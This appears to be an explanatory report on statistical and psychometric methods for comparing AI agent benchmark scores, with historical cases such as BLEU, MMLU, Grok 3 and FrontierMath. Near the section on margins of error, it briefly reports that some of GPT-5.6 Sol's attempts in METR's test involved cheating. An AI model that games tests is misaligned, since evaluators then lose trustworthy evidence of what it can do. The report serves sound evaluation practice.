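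GPT-5.5's lead in pass@1 on UK AISI's expert tasks would be statistically significant for similar tasks if r, the correlation between the two models' results across tasks, were above about 0.68. It could easily be that high for two models from the same developer. UK AISI can check this, but readers can't, because OpenAI's card gives neither the correlation nor the results for each task.

A small benchmark that records a single pass or fail for each task can detect only large differences between agents. An exact sign test compares two agents using only the tasks that one solved and the other did not. If all of these tasks favour the same agent, six give a p-value of 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05, and five give 0.06. On OpenAI's cyber range, GPT-5.5 solved every scenario that GPT-5.4 solved and three more, which gives a p-value of 0.25. In UK AISI's pass@5 results, the lead of 19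 tasks to 15 gives a p-value between 0.13 and 0.29, depending on how many tasks both models solved.

### Tasks that resemble one another

Standard errors are also too small when tasks come in related groups, because an agent that solves one task in a group is more likely to solve the others. Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error. For every pair of tasks in the same group, he multiplies the two results' differences from the overall mean. He sums these products, counting each pair in both orders, divides the sum by the square of the number of tasks, and adds this to the square of the ordinary standard error. The square root of the total is the clustered standard error. The correction is close to zero if the tasks in a group are unrelated, and if they always have the same result, the group counts as a single observation.

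In Miller's tests with Anthropic models, accounting for clustering tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in ten languages, and rose by a tenth on the reading test RACE-H.

Agent benchmarks also contain groups of related tasks. Nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, and several hacking challenges may use the same vulnerable program. For a hypothetical benchmark with 100 tasks in 20 groups of five, and a correlation of 0.5 within groups, the standard error is 1.7 times what it would be if the tasks were independent. The 100 tasks give about as much information as 33 independent ones. However, Bowyer and colleagues found that when there are few groups, even clustered standard errors gave intervals that missed the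 true value too often.

### Stopping early

Giving every task the same number of attempts can waste money, since five successes in a row on an easy task leave less uncertainty than a mix of successes and failures. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, an add-on for Inspect that stops repeating a task, or a whole group of tasks, once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because one rare success may be the most important result of a safety test.

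In UK AISI's trials, optstop cut the number of planned attempts by 57% to 97% without materially changing the scores. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, reports these savings for a design with 200 items and ten repetitions of each. The trials used question sets such as MATH and GPQA Diamond. An agent evaluation with 21 tasks and five attempts at each has far fewer attempts to cut, but each one can cost far more.

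Evaluators should decide when to stop running attempts based on the precision of the estimated success rate, never on whether the agent has succeeded. Suppose an evaluator stops each task after the first success, or after five attempts if none succeeds, and then averages the success rates across tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 50% on every task would score 69% on average.

### What a bare "±" leaves out

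Many papers that introduce agent benchmarks report scores without formal confidence intervals. *FLYAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) lists SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld among the influential examples. It does report intervals for its own benchmark, which tests agents on finding facts about 100 fruit-fly genes in the scientific literature.

Where reports do give a margin, the same symbol or shaded band can mean quite different things.

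| Source | Published figure | What the margin shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 31.4% ± 1.0% | Standard deviation of single runs |
| Milletarì and Kundu | 0.624 ± 0.034 | One standard error, for similar tasks |
| UK AISI, in OpenAI's card | 66.7% ± 15.9% | Apparently a 95% margin for similar tasks |
| UK AISI, chart of "The Last Ones" | Shaded band | Lowest to highest run |
| Zhang and colleagues | 95% interval | Effect of drawing a different set of genes |

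A reader has to convert these margins to compare them. Milletarì and Kundu's 0.034 becomes a 95% margin of 6.7 points. The 1.0 from Bjarnason and colleagues becomes a margin of about 0.6 points for the mean of ten runs, and applies only to those 500 tasks. The band from lowest to highest run can't be converted. It tends to widen as the evaluator adds runs, while a confidence interval narrows.

A report that gives a "±" should therefore also state the confidence level, the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each, whether the margin applies to the success rate on those tasks alone or on similar tasks in general, and the method, including any correction for related tasks. GPT-5.5's pass@1, for example, has a 95% margin of 15.9 points for tasks similar to the 21 tested. A reader who mistook this for one standard error would think the 95% margin was 31 points, and one who applied it to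 the 21 tasks themselves would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about two and a half.

Even a fully labelled margin of error accounts only for random variation. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the attempts with cheating moved the estimated time horizon well outside the 95% interval. A faulty grader or an unsuitable scaffold can also shift a score by 20 points or more, and running more attempts would narrow the margin without correcting that error.

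## Comparing results from different task sets with methods from psychometrics

A margin of error accounts for chance in one laboratory's results, but it doesn't help a reader compare two reports that used different tasks, because one set may be harder. Exam boards have the same problem. An admissions test has different questions in March and June, yet universities compare the scores directly. Professional certification also depends on such comparisons, as Haertel explains in *The behavior of linking items in test equating* (2004), because fairness requires the passing standard to stay constant over time. Psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities with tests, has several methods for putting such results on one scale.

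### Interchangeable scores and weaker links

Equating adjusts the scores on two versions of a test so that people can use them interchangeably. Suppose the same group of agents averages 60% on version A, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and 50% on version B, with a standard deviation of 20. Linear equating matches scores that are the same number of standard deviations above or below average, so 70% on B corresponds to 75% on A (both are one standard deviation above average). Equipercentile equating matches percentile ranks instead, so the 80th-percentile score on B corresponds to the 80th-percentile score on A.

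In a report from the US National Academies, "equating" applies only to test versions built to the same blueprint, with about the same difficulty and reliability, and given under the same conditions for the same purposes. Kolen, a specialist in test scores, likewise requires the content and testing conditions to stay constant. The criteria Brennan reproduces include symmetry (converting a score from A to B and back returns the original score), equity (test takers have no reason to prefer either version) and subpopulation invariance (one conversion works for every group). Under the last criterion, a conversion calculated from Claude models should also hold for GPT models.

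*Testing Standards*, from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), introduces the rulebook that three American professional associations publish jointly. Under the 2014 edition, test developers should support any claim that scores from two versions of a test are interchangeable. Developers who link the versions through shared questions, called anchors, should also describe how well the anchors represent the whole test.

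Most pairs of agent benchmarks fail these conditions, which leaves the weaker links that the National Academies describe.

| Link | When it applies | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | Same blueprint, difficulty, reliability and conditions | Interchangeable scores |
| Calibration | Same ability, but different difficulty or reliability | A common scale, with different margins of error |
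| Projection | Different but related abilities | A prediction of one score from another |
| Moderation | Different abilities | Matched score distributions, or a judgement by experts |

Projection fails the symmetry criterion because predictions shrink toward the average. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8 and equal spreads, an agent that scores 20 points above average on the first is predicted to score 16 points above average on the second. Using that 16 to predict the agent's score on the first benchmark gives 12.8 points above average instead of the original 20.

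*Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for the field, lists several ways to collect data for linking scores on two versions of a test. In a single-group design, the same people take both versions. In a design with nonequivalent groups and an anchor test, each group takes one version, and some questions appear in both. Exam boards often need anchors because students who take both versions get tired and remember questions. Agents normally start every attempt afresh, so an evaluator with access to both task sets can run the same agents on both. Anchors are useful when laboratories keep their tasks secret or won't share an unreleased model.

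### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory gives each agent an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, b, on the same scale. The chance that the agent succeeds is:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The number a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger agents from weaker ones. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a is 1 for every task. The two-parameter version estimates a separately for each task.

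| Ability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, a = 1 | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Chance of success, a = 2 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Under the Rasch model, if one agent has twice another's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) on one task, it has twice the odds on every task. This makes it possible to compare agents that attempted different tasks. The manual for the statistics program Stata calls this property invariance. If the model fits exactly, an estimate of ability should not depend on which items produced it, apart from sampling error.

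*CWE-bench* (2026) applied the Rasch model to 11 agents that each made four attempts at 250 security tasks. Because every agent had the same tasks and number of attempts, ranking the agents by ability gave the same order as ranking them by pass@1 rate. The model also placed tasks and agents on a common scale. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted success rate was 77% for the top group of agents, 61% for the middle group and 42% for the bottom group, so the top group had about 4.6 times the odds of success of the bottom group. Sixty-six tasks had a difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so that agent would probably fail them more often than not.

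*Position* (2025) points out that the two-parameter version can give two models with equal accuracy different ability estimates if their errors fall on tasks with different discrimination. This may improve the estimates, but readers who see only them can't tell why one agent ranks higher. A report that uses the two-parameter version should therefore also show the plain success rates.

### Ten anchor tasks

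Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks. One laboratory runs agent X on 30 of them, and another runs agent Y on 30. Ten tasks, called anchors, are in both sets. Agent X scores 73% and agent Y scores 58%. Agent Y may be weaker, or its tasks may be harder. Comparing the two agents' scores on the anchor tasks distinguishes these explanations.

| | Agent X | Agent Y, if its tasks are harder | Agent Y, if it is weaker |
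|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's other 20 tasks | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Ten anchor tasks | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| Reported score, 30 tasks | 73% | 58% | 58% |

In the middle column, agent X's odds of success on the anchors are 60/40, or 1.5, and agent Y's are 75/25, or 3. Agent Y therefore has twice agent X's odds, and the Rasch model applies the same ratio to the tasks that only one of them attempted. On the 20 tasks that only agent X attempted, its odds are 4, so agent Y's would be 8, a success rate of 89%. On the 20 that only agent Y attempted, its odds are 1, so agent X's would be 0.5, a success rate of 33%. Over all 50 tasks, agent X would score about 57% and agent Y about 71%, so agent Y is the stronger agent even though its published score is lower.

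In the last column, agent Y has only about 55% of agent X's odds on the anchors. The same calculation gives agent X 75% on all 50 tasks and agent Y 62%. Both columns have the same reported score of 58%, so only the separate result on the anchors could settle the question. (The example treats tasks within each group as equally difficult. With varied difficulties, software has to estimate a value for every task, but the principle is the same.)

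With only two agents, the ranking depends entirely on the ten anchors, as it would in a plain comparison on shared tasks. The other 40 tasks affect only the estimated scores on the full benchmark. The anchors also limit the precision of the comparison. If each laboratory made ten attempts per task, the 95% confidence interval for these ten tasks would put agent Y's odds in the middle column at 1.1 to 3.7 times agent X's. With one attempt per task, the interval would run from about 0.3 to 13, which is too wide to show which agent is stronger.

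Laboratories can improve the link by sharing an agent as well as tasks. Suppose both also run a public agent, Z, which scores 80% on the first laboratory's other 20 tasks and 33% on the second's. Agent X matches agent Z on the first group, and agent Y has twice agent Z's odds of success on the second. This again gives agent Y twice agent X's odds, this time based on the 40 tasks that the laboratories don't share. Both laboratories need to run the same version of agent Z with the same scaffold and budget.

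### Where to spend the next hundred attempts

Generalizability theory estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each part of a test. According to the tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), it also estimates how far a score obtained under one set of conditions generalizes to other conditions the researcher considers equally acceptable. For agents, those conditions include the tasks, the scaffold and the attempt.

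The evaluator first chooses what to measure. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) chooses the AI system, whereas earlier applications to language models chose the individual question. If an evaluator wants to compare language models across scaffolds, we can write a score as:

score = average + model + task + scaffold + (model × task) + (model × scaffold) + (task × scaffold) + attempt noise

An interaction such as model × task means that some tasks suit one model better than another. A pilot experiment, or G-study, estimates the variance of each term. A D-study then uses these variances to predict the error of other designs. With T tasks, S scaffolds and R attempts at each task in each scaffold, the error in ranking models has this variance:

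relative error = V(model × task)/T + V(model × scaffold)/S + V(attempt noise)/(T × S × R)

The generalizability coefficient is V(model)/(V(model) + relative error). It is near 1 when score differences mostly reflect differences between the models. Suppose a pilot gives variances, in squared percentage points, of 100 for the model, 400 for model × task, 16 for model × scaffold and 1,000 for attempt noise.

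| Tasks | Scaffolds | Attempts per task in each scaffold | Attempts per model | Error | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 5.8 points | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 5.5 points | 0.77 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 100 | 5.1 points | 0.79 |
| 50 | 1 | 20 | 1,000 | 5.0 points | 0.80 |

Splitting 100 attempts between two scaffolds gives nearly as accurate a result as making 1,000 attempts in one. With a single scaffold, the model × scaffold term contributes 4 points of error no matter how many tasks or attempts the evaluator adds. *Ask Which, Not How Good* identifies a similar floor on error in benchmarks that use a language model as the judge, and calls running more items to get below it "futile". A buyer who will use only one scaffold can ignore the model × scaffold term, because performance in other scaffolds doesn't matter to them.

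Comparing results from two laboratories is harder than ranking models within one test. When all models attempt the same tasks in the same scaffold, hard tasks lower every score without changing the ranking. When each laboratory chooses its own tasks and scaffold, the variances of the task and scaffold terms also count as error. If those variances are 900 and 25 in the example, and we ignore the task × scaffold interaction, the standard error of the difference between two models is 8.2 points in a shared test and 12.4 points across laboratories. Both figures are for 50 tasks, one scaffold and two attempts per task.

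*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot that varies the factors likely to differ in real use. A pilot with only two or three scaffolds gives a very rough estimate of the variance between scaffolds, so evaluators should treat the resulting plan as a guide.

### How much of an agent's ability belongs to the scaffold

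Few agents appear on more than one leaderboard, but their models and scaffolds often do. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) used this overlap to link four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, which tests speeding up programs. It defined an agent's ability as the sum of its model's ability and its scaffold's ability. This makes it possible to predict results for an untested combination of model and scaffold, provided that both appear in the data.

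Summing the two abilities leaves out any advantage specific to a pair. Bulut (2026) tested this in *Model or Scaffold?* by including a separate term for the pair. The percentages below are shares of the variance in ability.

| Results | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs with overlapping models and scaffolds | 81% | 14% | 5% |
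| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The 38% in the top row is unreliable. Of the 111 models on SWE-bench Verified, 93 appeared in only one scaffold, so the data can't separate most models' abilities from the effects of their scaffolds. The 35 overlapping runs are better evidence, but they are few, and the 95% interval for the scaffold's share runs from 2% to 39%.

Even if the pairing of model and scaffold explains only a small share of the variation in results, it can matter to a user. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a pair one standard deviation better than expected would succeed 58% of the time on a task where we would expect 50%. Among the overlapping runs on SWE-bench Verified, such a pair would succeed 64% of the time. Liu and colleagues (2026), whose work Bulut summarizes, found that the ranking of scaffolds can reverse from one model to another.

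The model's large share also depends on which models are in the data. The SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and their scores range from 0.4% to 79.2%. The leading models of a single month are much closer in ability, so the scaffold could easily account for more of the difference in their scores.

Bulut's most useful test for linking was to hide some runs and predict their scores. When the model and the scaffold had each appeared in other runs, but never together, the average error on SWE-bench Verified was 7.4 points, compared with 7.2 from averaging the same model's other runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the more elaborate method did slightly better than averaging, with an error of 4.1 points rather than 4.9. When only the model or only the scaffold had appeared before, the error was about 11 points on both benchmarks.

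Knowing the tasks' difficulties helped more. On 25 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an agent's plain success rate differed from its score on the full benchmark by 7.0 points on average. Adjusting for difficulty reduced the error to 4.8 points, and choosing each task to match the agent's estimated ability reduced it to 3.2.

### Composite capability indices

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The method uses the logistic formula above, but replaces each task with a whole benchmark and each success or failure with a model's average score on that benchmark. The dataset contained 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible combinations.

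The scale has no natural unit, and it has no natural zero because adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On their scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. They estimated that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks and a different scale, and publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

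Ho and colleagues list several weaknesses in the index. Many scores came from outside sources that used different scaffolds. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index, although its results would be the same. Few models score well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so the index probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are.

CAISI applies the Rasch model to individual tasks. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, gave equal weight to five domains, and controlled the scaffold and token budget. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 (±28) and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 (±28). Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, this implies a 93% success rate for GPT-5.5.

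CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond, its benchmark of hacking puzzles, and used the fitted difficulties to estimate a score of 32% on the whole benchmark. It labeled this figure as an estimate. Other laboratories should label such estimates too, because readers would otherwise take them for measured success rates.

An index also needs construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is named after. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model matched models released about two months before it. Accurate scores can support both conclusions, because the choice of benchmarks determines what "capability" means. CAISI's conclusion is a more credible measure of general ability, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and some of them were not public.

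Ho and colleagues compared their index with METR's time horizons and found a strong relationship (R² = 0.85). This supports the index only to a degree, because both measures have risen steadily with each generation of models, and any two quantities that rise together will be strongly correlated.

### Where the assumptions fail

All these examples give an agent a single ability score, which can hide differences between kinds of task. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, was similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability but to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking. It was therefore six months behind on the overall scale and four months behind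 on the hacking scale.

Separate scales for separate domains reduce the problem. Evaluators can find out how many scales they need with factor analysis, a method for finding groups of tasks on which the same agents do well. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends publishing results for each task, partly so that outsiders can run such checks. The result may still be debatable. According to *One Capability or Many?* (2026), tests of benchmarks' internal structure and tests of their predictive power give conflicting results for benchmarks of economically useful work.

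The Rasch model also assumes that a task is equally hard for all agents of equal ability. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) notes that estimated difficulty can also reflect other features, such as the grader's strictness and the task's familiarity. A task whose solution appeared in one developer's training data will be much easier for that developer's models.

Suppose agent Y solved three of the ten anchors in all ten attempts because its model had been trained on the solutions. Its success rate on the other seven would be 64%. If agent X solved each anchor in 60% of its attempts, agent Y's odds of success on those seven would be only 1.2 times agent X's. Excluding the three anchors would reduce agent Y's estimated lead on the full benchmark from 13 points to 4.

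Exam boards look for such questions and drop them from the link. An evaluator can estimate each anchor's difficulty separately for each model family and remove the anchors whose estimates differ by far more than chance allows. This requires repeated attempts, because an agent with a 64% chance of success would succeed ten times out of ten only about 1% of the time, whereas a single success would not be surprising. The evaluator should fix the rule for removing anchors in advance, and the report should give the linked score with and without the dropped anchors. Sometimes the difference in difficulty reflects real skill. If the three anchors were all attacks on websites, agent Y may be good at those, and dropping them would hide that skill.

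Small numbers of agents cause a different problem. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually have far fewer test takers and far more items than exams for people. Bulut cites their finding that 30 test takers are too few to estimate item parameters well. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that the abilities of language models don't always follow the bell curve that traditional methods assume.

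The worst estimates come from tasks that every model solves or every model fails. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) explains that the estimated difficulty of such a task goes toward infinity. The estimated discrimination also goes toward infinity when a task perfectly separates strong models from weak ones. The paper used results from 192 models, whereas many agent benchmarks have results from a dozen.

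With few agents, the Rasch model is the safer choice because it estimates only one number per task. On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut found that the two-parameter version fitted better, but the abilities estimated by the two versions correlated at 0.995. The Stanford AIMS Lab's guide to measuring AI finds that both versions fit AI benchmark data well, although they were developed for testing people. Evaluators can also simulate results from their fitted model and check whether the method recovers the known abilities. In Bulut's simulations with 15 models and 6 scaffolds, the average error for model-scaffold combinations that had not been run was about 5 points when pair effects were small and 14 when they were large.

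The number of agents can also be misleading. If 12 of 15 agents use models from one developer, the estimated difficulties mainly describe what is hard for that developer's models, and the margins of error will be too small. A simple check is to repeat the analysis with one model family left out at a time. If the comparison changes direction, the link between the task sets isn't good enough to publish. Tasks can be related too, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cautions that some AI benchmarks may violate the assumption that results on different items are independent once ability is accounted for.

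Saturated anchors add almost no information. Under the Rasch model, the information from one attempt is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. About five attempts at a 95% success rate, or 25 at 99%, provide as much information as one at 50%. *a benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, makes the same point about whole benchmarks, which are most sensitive to abilities near their own difficulty. Small errors also look large near 100%. An increase from 97% to 99% triples the odds of success, which is about 200 points on CAISI's scale, and one faulty task in fifty could cause it.

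Old public anchors may be contaminated for every recent model. If the contamination helps two agents equally, the comparison between them may still be valid, but any new tasks will look harder than they are. A laboratory would then overestimate an agent's ability from its score on those new tasks. Private anchors reduce this risk, as does replacing a few anchors in each round while keeping enough old ones to connect the results.

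### When a linked score is justified

| Results to compare | Justified comparison |
|---|---|
| Random halves of one benchmark, with the same set-up | Equated scores |
| Different subsets of one benchmark, with enough sound anchors | Linked scores with a margin of error |
| Different benchmarks for similar skills, with many agents in common | A composite index, for broad trends |
| Few anchors, or anchors that fail the checks | Success rates on the shared tasks only |
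| No tasks or agents in common | None |

In the widely used textbook *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking: Methods and Practices*, Kolen and Brennan suggest that anchors should normally make up at least a fifth of a test and resemble a small version of it. For agent benchmarks, the anchors should cover the same categories and range of difficulty as the full set. For example, ten easy web puzzles would be poor anchors for two sets that otherwise consist of long network attacks, even if the puzzles made up a third of each set.

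An anchor must also be the same task in both tests, with the same files, grader and version. Between Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1, for example, only the 61 tasks that were not repaired could serve as anchors. If the two tests set different token limits, the lower limit can make a long task such as "The Last Ones" impossible. Short anchors would not reveal this, because agents can finish them under either limit.

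Linked scores are good enough for following trends or deciding which models to test further. They are much weaker evidence that a model is below a danger threshold, because the estimate covers tasks that the agent never attempted. A laboratory that wants to draw that conclusion should run the missing tasks. If it can run only a few, it can still test the link on a random sample. In the example, the link implies that agent Y would succeed in about 89% of attempts at the first laboratory's other tasks. If agent Y succeeds in only 60% of attempts at a random sample of those tasks, the laboratories should withdraw the linked score and compare the two agents only on the tasks that both attempted.

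## Earlier disputes over metrics in machine learning and how they were settled

Machine learning researchers were comparing scores that were not comparable long before agent benchmarks existed. Their disputes over scores in translation, multiple-choice tests, mathematics and reinforcement learning involved undisclosed settings, different numbers of attempts and too few runs, which are also problems with today's agent success rates. Some of the remedies they tried worked much better than others.

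### BLEU scores in machine translation

BLEU was for many years the main measure of machine translation. It compares a program's translation with a human one, called the reference, using four precisions. The first, p₁, is the share of the program's words that also appear in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the corresponding shares for two-, three- and four-word sequences. In the usual version of the formula given in *TensorBLEU* (2025), the score is BP × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4), where BP is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. Researchers normally multiply the result by 100.

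The score depends on how the software divides the text into words. Suppose the reference contains "rich-text" and the program writes "rich-format". Software that treats each as one word finds no match, while software that splits them at the hyphen gives credit for "rich".

Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the output of a single translation system in several common ways.

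| Preparation of the text | German to English | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Basic word splitting | 31.2 | 33.3 |
| Basic, with compounds split | 31.7 | 33.3 |
| Official script of the main translation conference | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| Official script, ignoring capital letters | 34.2 | 32.8 |

Switching from basic splitting to the official script raises the German score by 1.8 points and lowers the Russian one by 1.3, so readers can't convert scores from one method to the other by adding a constant. Many papers claimed improvements smaller than these differences.

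Post noticed the problem partly because an early version of Post's own software had mistakenly altered the reference translations, which shifted scores by half a point. Post then checked seven influential papers and could not determine the exact settings used in four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Even the test set could be ambiguous, since the 2014 English–German set existed in versions of 2,737 and 3,004 sentences and researchers often didn't specify which they had used. By contrast, OpenAI at least listed the tasks missing from its 477-task run of SWE-bench Verified.

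Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a free program that downloads the reference translations itself and prepares the text in the official way. It also prints a signature, a short line of text that records the test set, word splitting, treatment of capitals and software version. Two SacreBLEU scores are comparable if they have the same signature.

Researchers were slow to adopt SacreBLEU. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020, of which 98.8% reported BLEU. SacreBLEU had become more popular since 2018 but was still far from standard, and its users often left out the signature. Some compared a SacreBLEU score with one from different software, which defeats the purpose. By 2025, *TensorBLEU* described SacreBLEU as the gold standard for published scores. That suggests it eventually became the standard, although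 a remark in one paper is much weaker evidence than a survey.

Standard settings had made BLEU scores comparable but had not made BLEU a better measure of translation quality, and specialists were losing confidence in it. In a 2020 Japanese–English competition, the system with the highest BLEU score led the runner-up by 1.1 points, but human judges ranked the runner-up first. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (2022) has the subtitle "Stop Using BLEU".

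### Three versions of MMLU

MMLU is a test of general knowledge with four possible answers per question. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the AI company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared the scores of eight models on three programs that were all supposed to measure MMLU performance.

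| Model | Original program | Stanford's HELM | EleutherAI's Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B ranked first in the Harness, the program the leaderboard used, but below both of the larger LLaMA models in the other two programs. Depending on the program, Falcon-7B scored anywhere from about the level of random guessing (25%) to slightly above LLaMA-7B.

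All three programs used the same questions and put five solved examples before each one, but they determined the model's answer differently. The original program compared only the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, even if another word was more probable. HELM used the text the model generated, so a model that produced some other word got no credit. The Harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both the letter and the text after it. The prompts also differed slightly, for example in whether the word "Choices" appeared before the answers.

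The volunteers who maintained the Harness rewrote its MMLU code to match the original program, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model on the leaderboard. In May 2024, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* found that differences between evaluations still made MMLU scores hard to compare. The Stanford researchers responded with a leaderboard that used the same simple prompts for all models, and they published every prompt and answer.

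Different software doesn't always produce different scores. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared several programs for running the GPQA Diamond science questions. The programs used different prompts and default temperatures, yet the scores developers reported matched those from independent runs. To find out whether a difference in settings matters, someone has to run the same model with both settings, as Hugging Face did.

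### Many samples against one: Gemini Ultra and Grok 3

In December 2023, Google compared its Gemini Ultra model's MMLU score with that of OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini Ultra's score came from a method that drew 32 samples per question, while GPT-4's came from ordinary prompting with five examples. The gap between the scores therefore combined any difference between the models with the benefit of the extra samples. A reader needs both models' scores under both methods to separate the two effects.

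A dispute over xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025 shows how much extra samples can affect a score. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) compares xAI's reported results on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Exam (AIME) with the score of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The highest Grok scores came from majority votes among 64 answers.

| Model | One answer | Majority vote among 64 |
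|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not in the comparison |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

Grok 3 came first and o3-mini-high last when the Grok models were scored by voting and OpenAI's on single answers, but the order reversed when all the models were scored on single answers. Voting added 16 points for Grok 3 and about 9 for Grok 3 mini, which changed which of the two xAI models looked better. The original lead was also small, since each question on a 15-question AIME paper is worth 6.7 points.

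An OpenAI employee pointed out on X that the scores were mismatched. The single-answer scores for the Grok models came from xAI itself, so critics could correct the comparison without running any tests.

An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published misleading comparisons too, although according to Tech Edition (2025) those mostly involved OpenAI's own models. An independent researcher then drew a chart showing nearly every model's score with the 64-answer vote. This was a better comparison, but it didn't lead to a common rule, and the safety reports of 2026 still use different counting rules.

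### o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI. When OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% for the released model (Crouse, 2025). The gap was similar for the smaller o3-mini, which scored over 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

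Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons for such gaps. OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold or more computing power, and it tested an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. The model had also changed, since OpenAI's December result came from a version it never released. The ARC Prize Foundation's tests on a different set of reasoning puzzles support this last explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released o3 did much worse on those puzzles than the December version.

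The model version, scaffold or computing power, rather than the new problems, probably accounts for most of the fall from 25% to 10%. A score of 25% on the original 180 problems means 45 solved. Epoch AI's 290 problems are a base set of 300 minus ten that it made public. If the base set still included all of the original 180, at least 35 of the 45 solved problems would be among the 290. Solving only those 35 again would give a score of 12%, and an agent would be unlikely to fail every other problem.

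OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, which gave outsiders another reason to want an independent test. Epoch AI conceded in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not explained this arrangement clearly enough. Epoch AI could test o3 only after OpenAI released the model, so the 25% figure was not independently checked for about four months.

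Epoch AI publishes the full prompt and token limit for the tests it runs, and gives the benchmark a new version number when the rules change. In November 2025, it raised the token limit tenfold and reran a selection of recent models. It also discloses failed requests. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% with 10 of 290 problems marked wrong because of connection errors, so readers can work out that its score might have been as high as 41%.

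Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives two figures and explains the use of each. The best single run had solved 29% of the problems, which is the relevant figure for someone who wants to use a model. Together, the models had solved 57% at least once, which is a better guide to what future models might do reliably.

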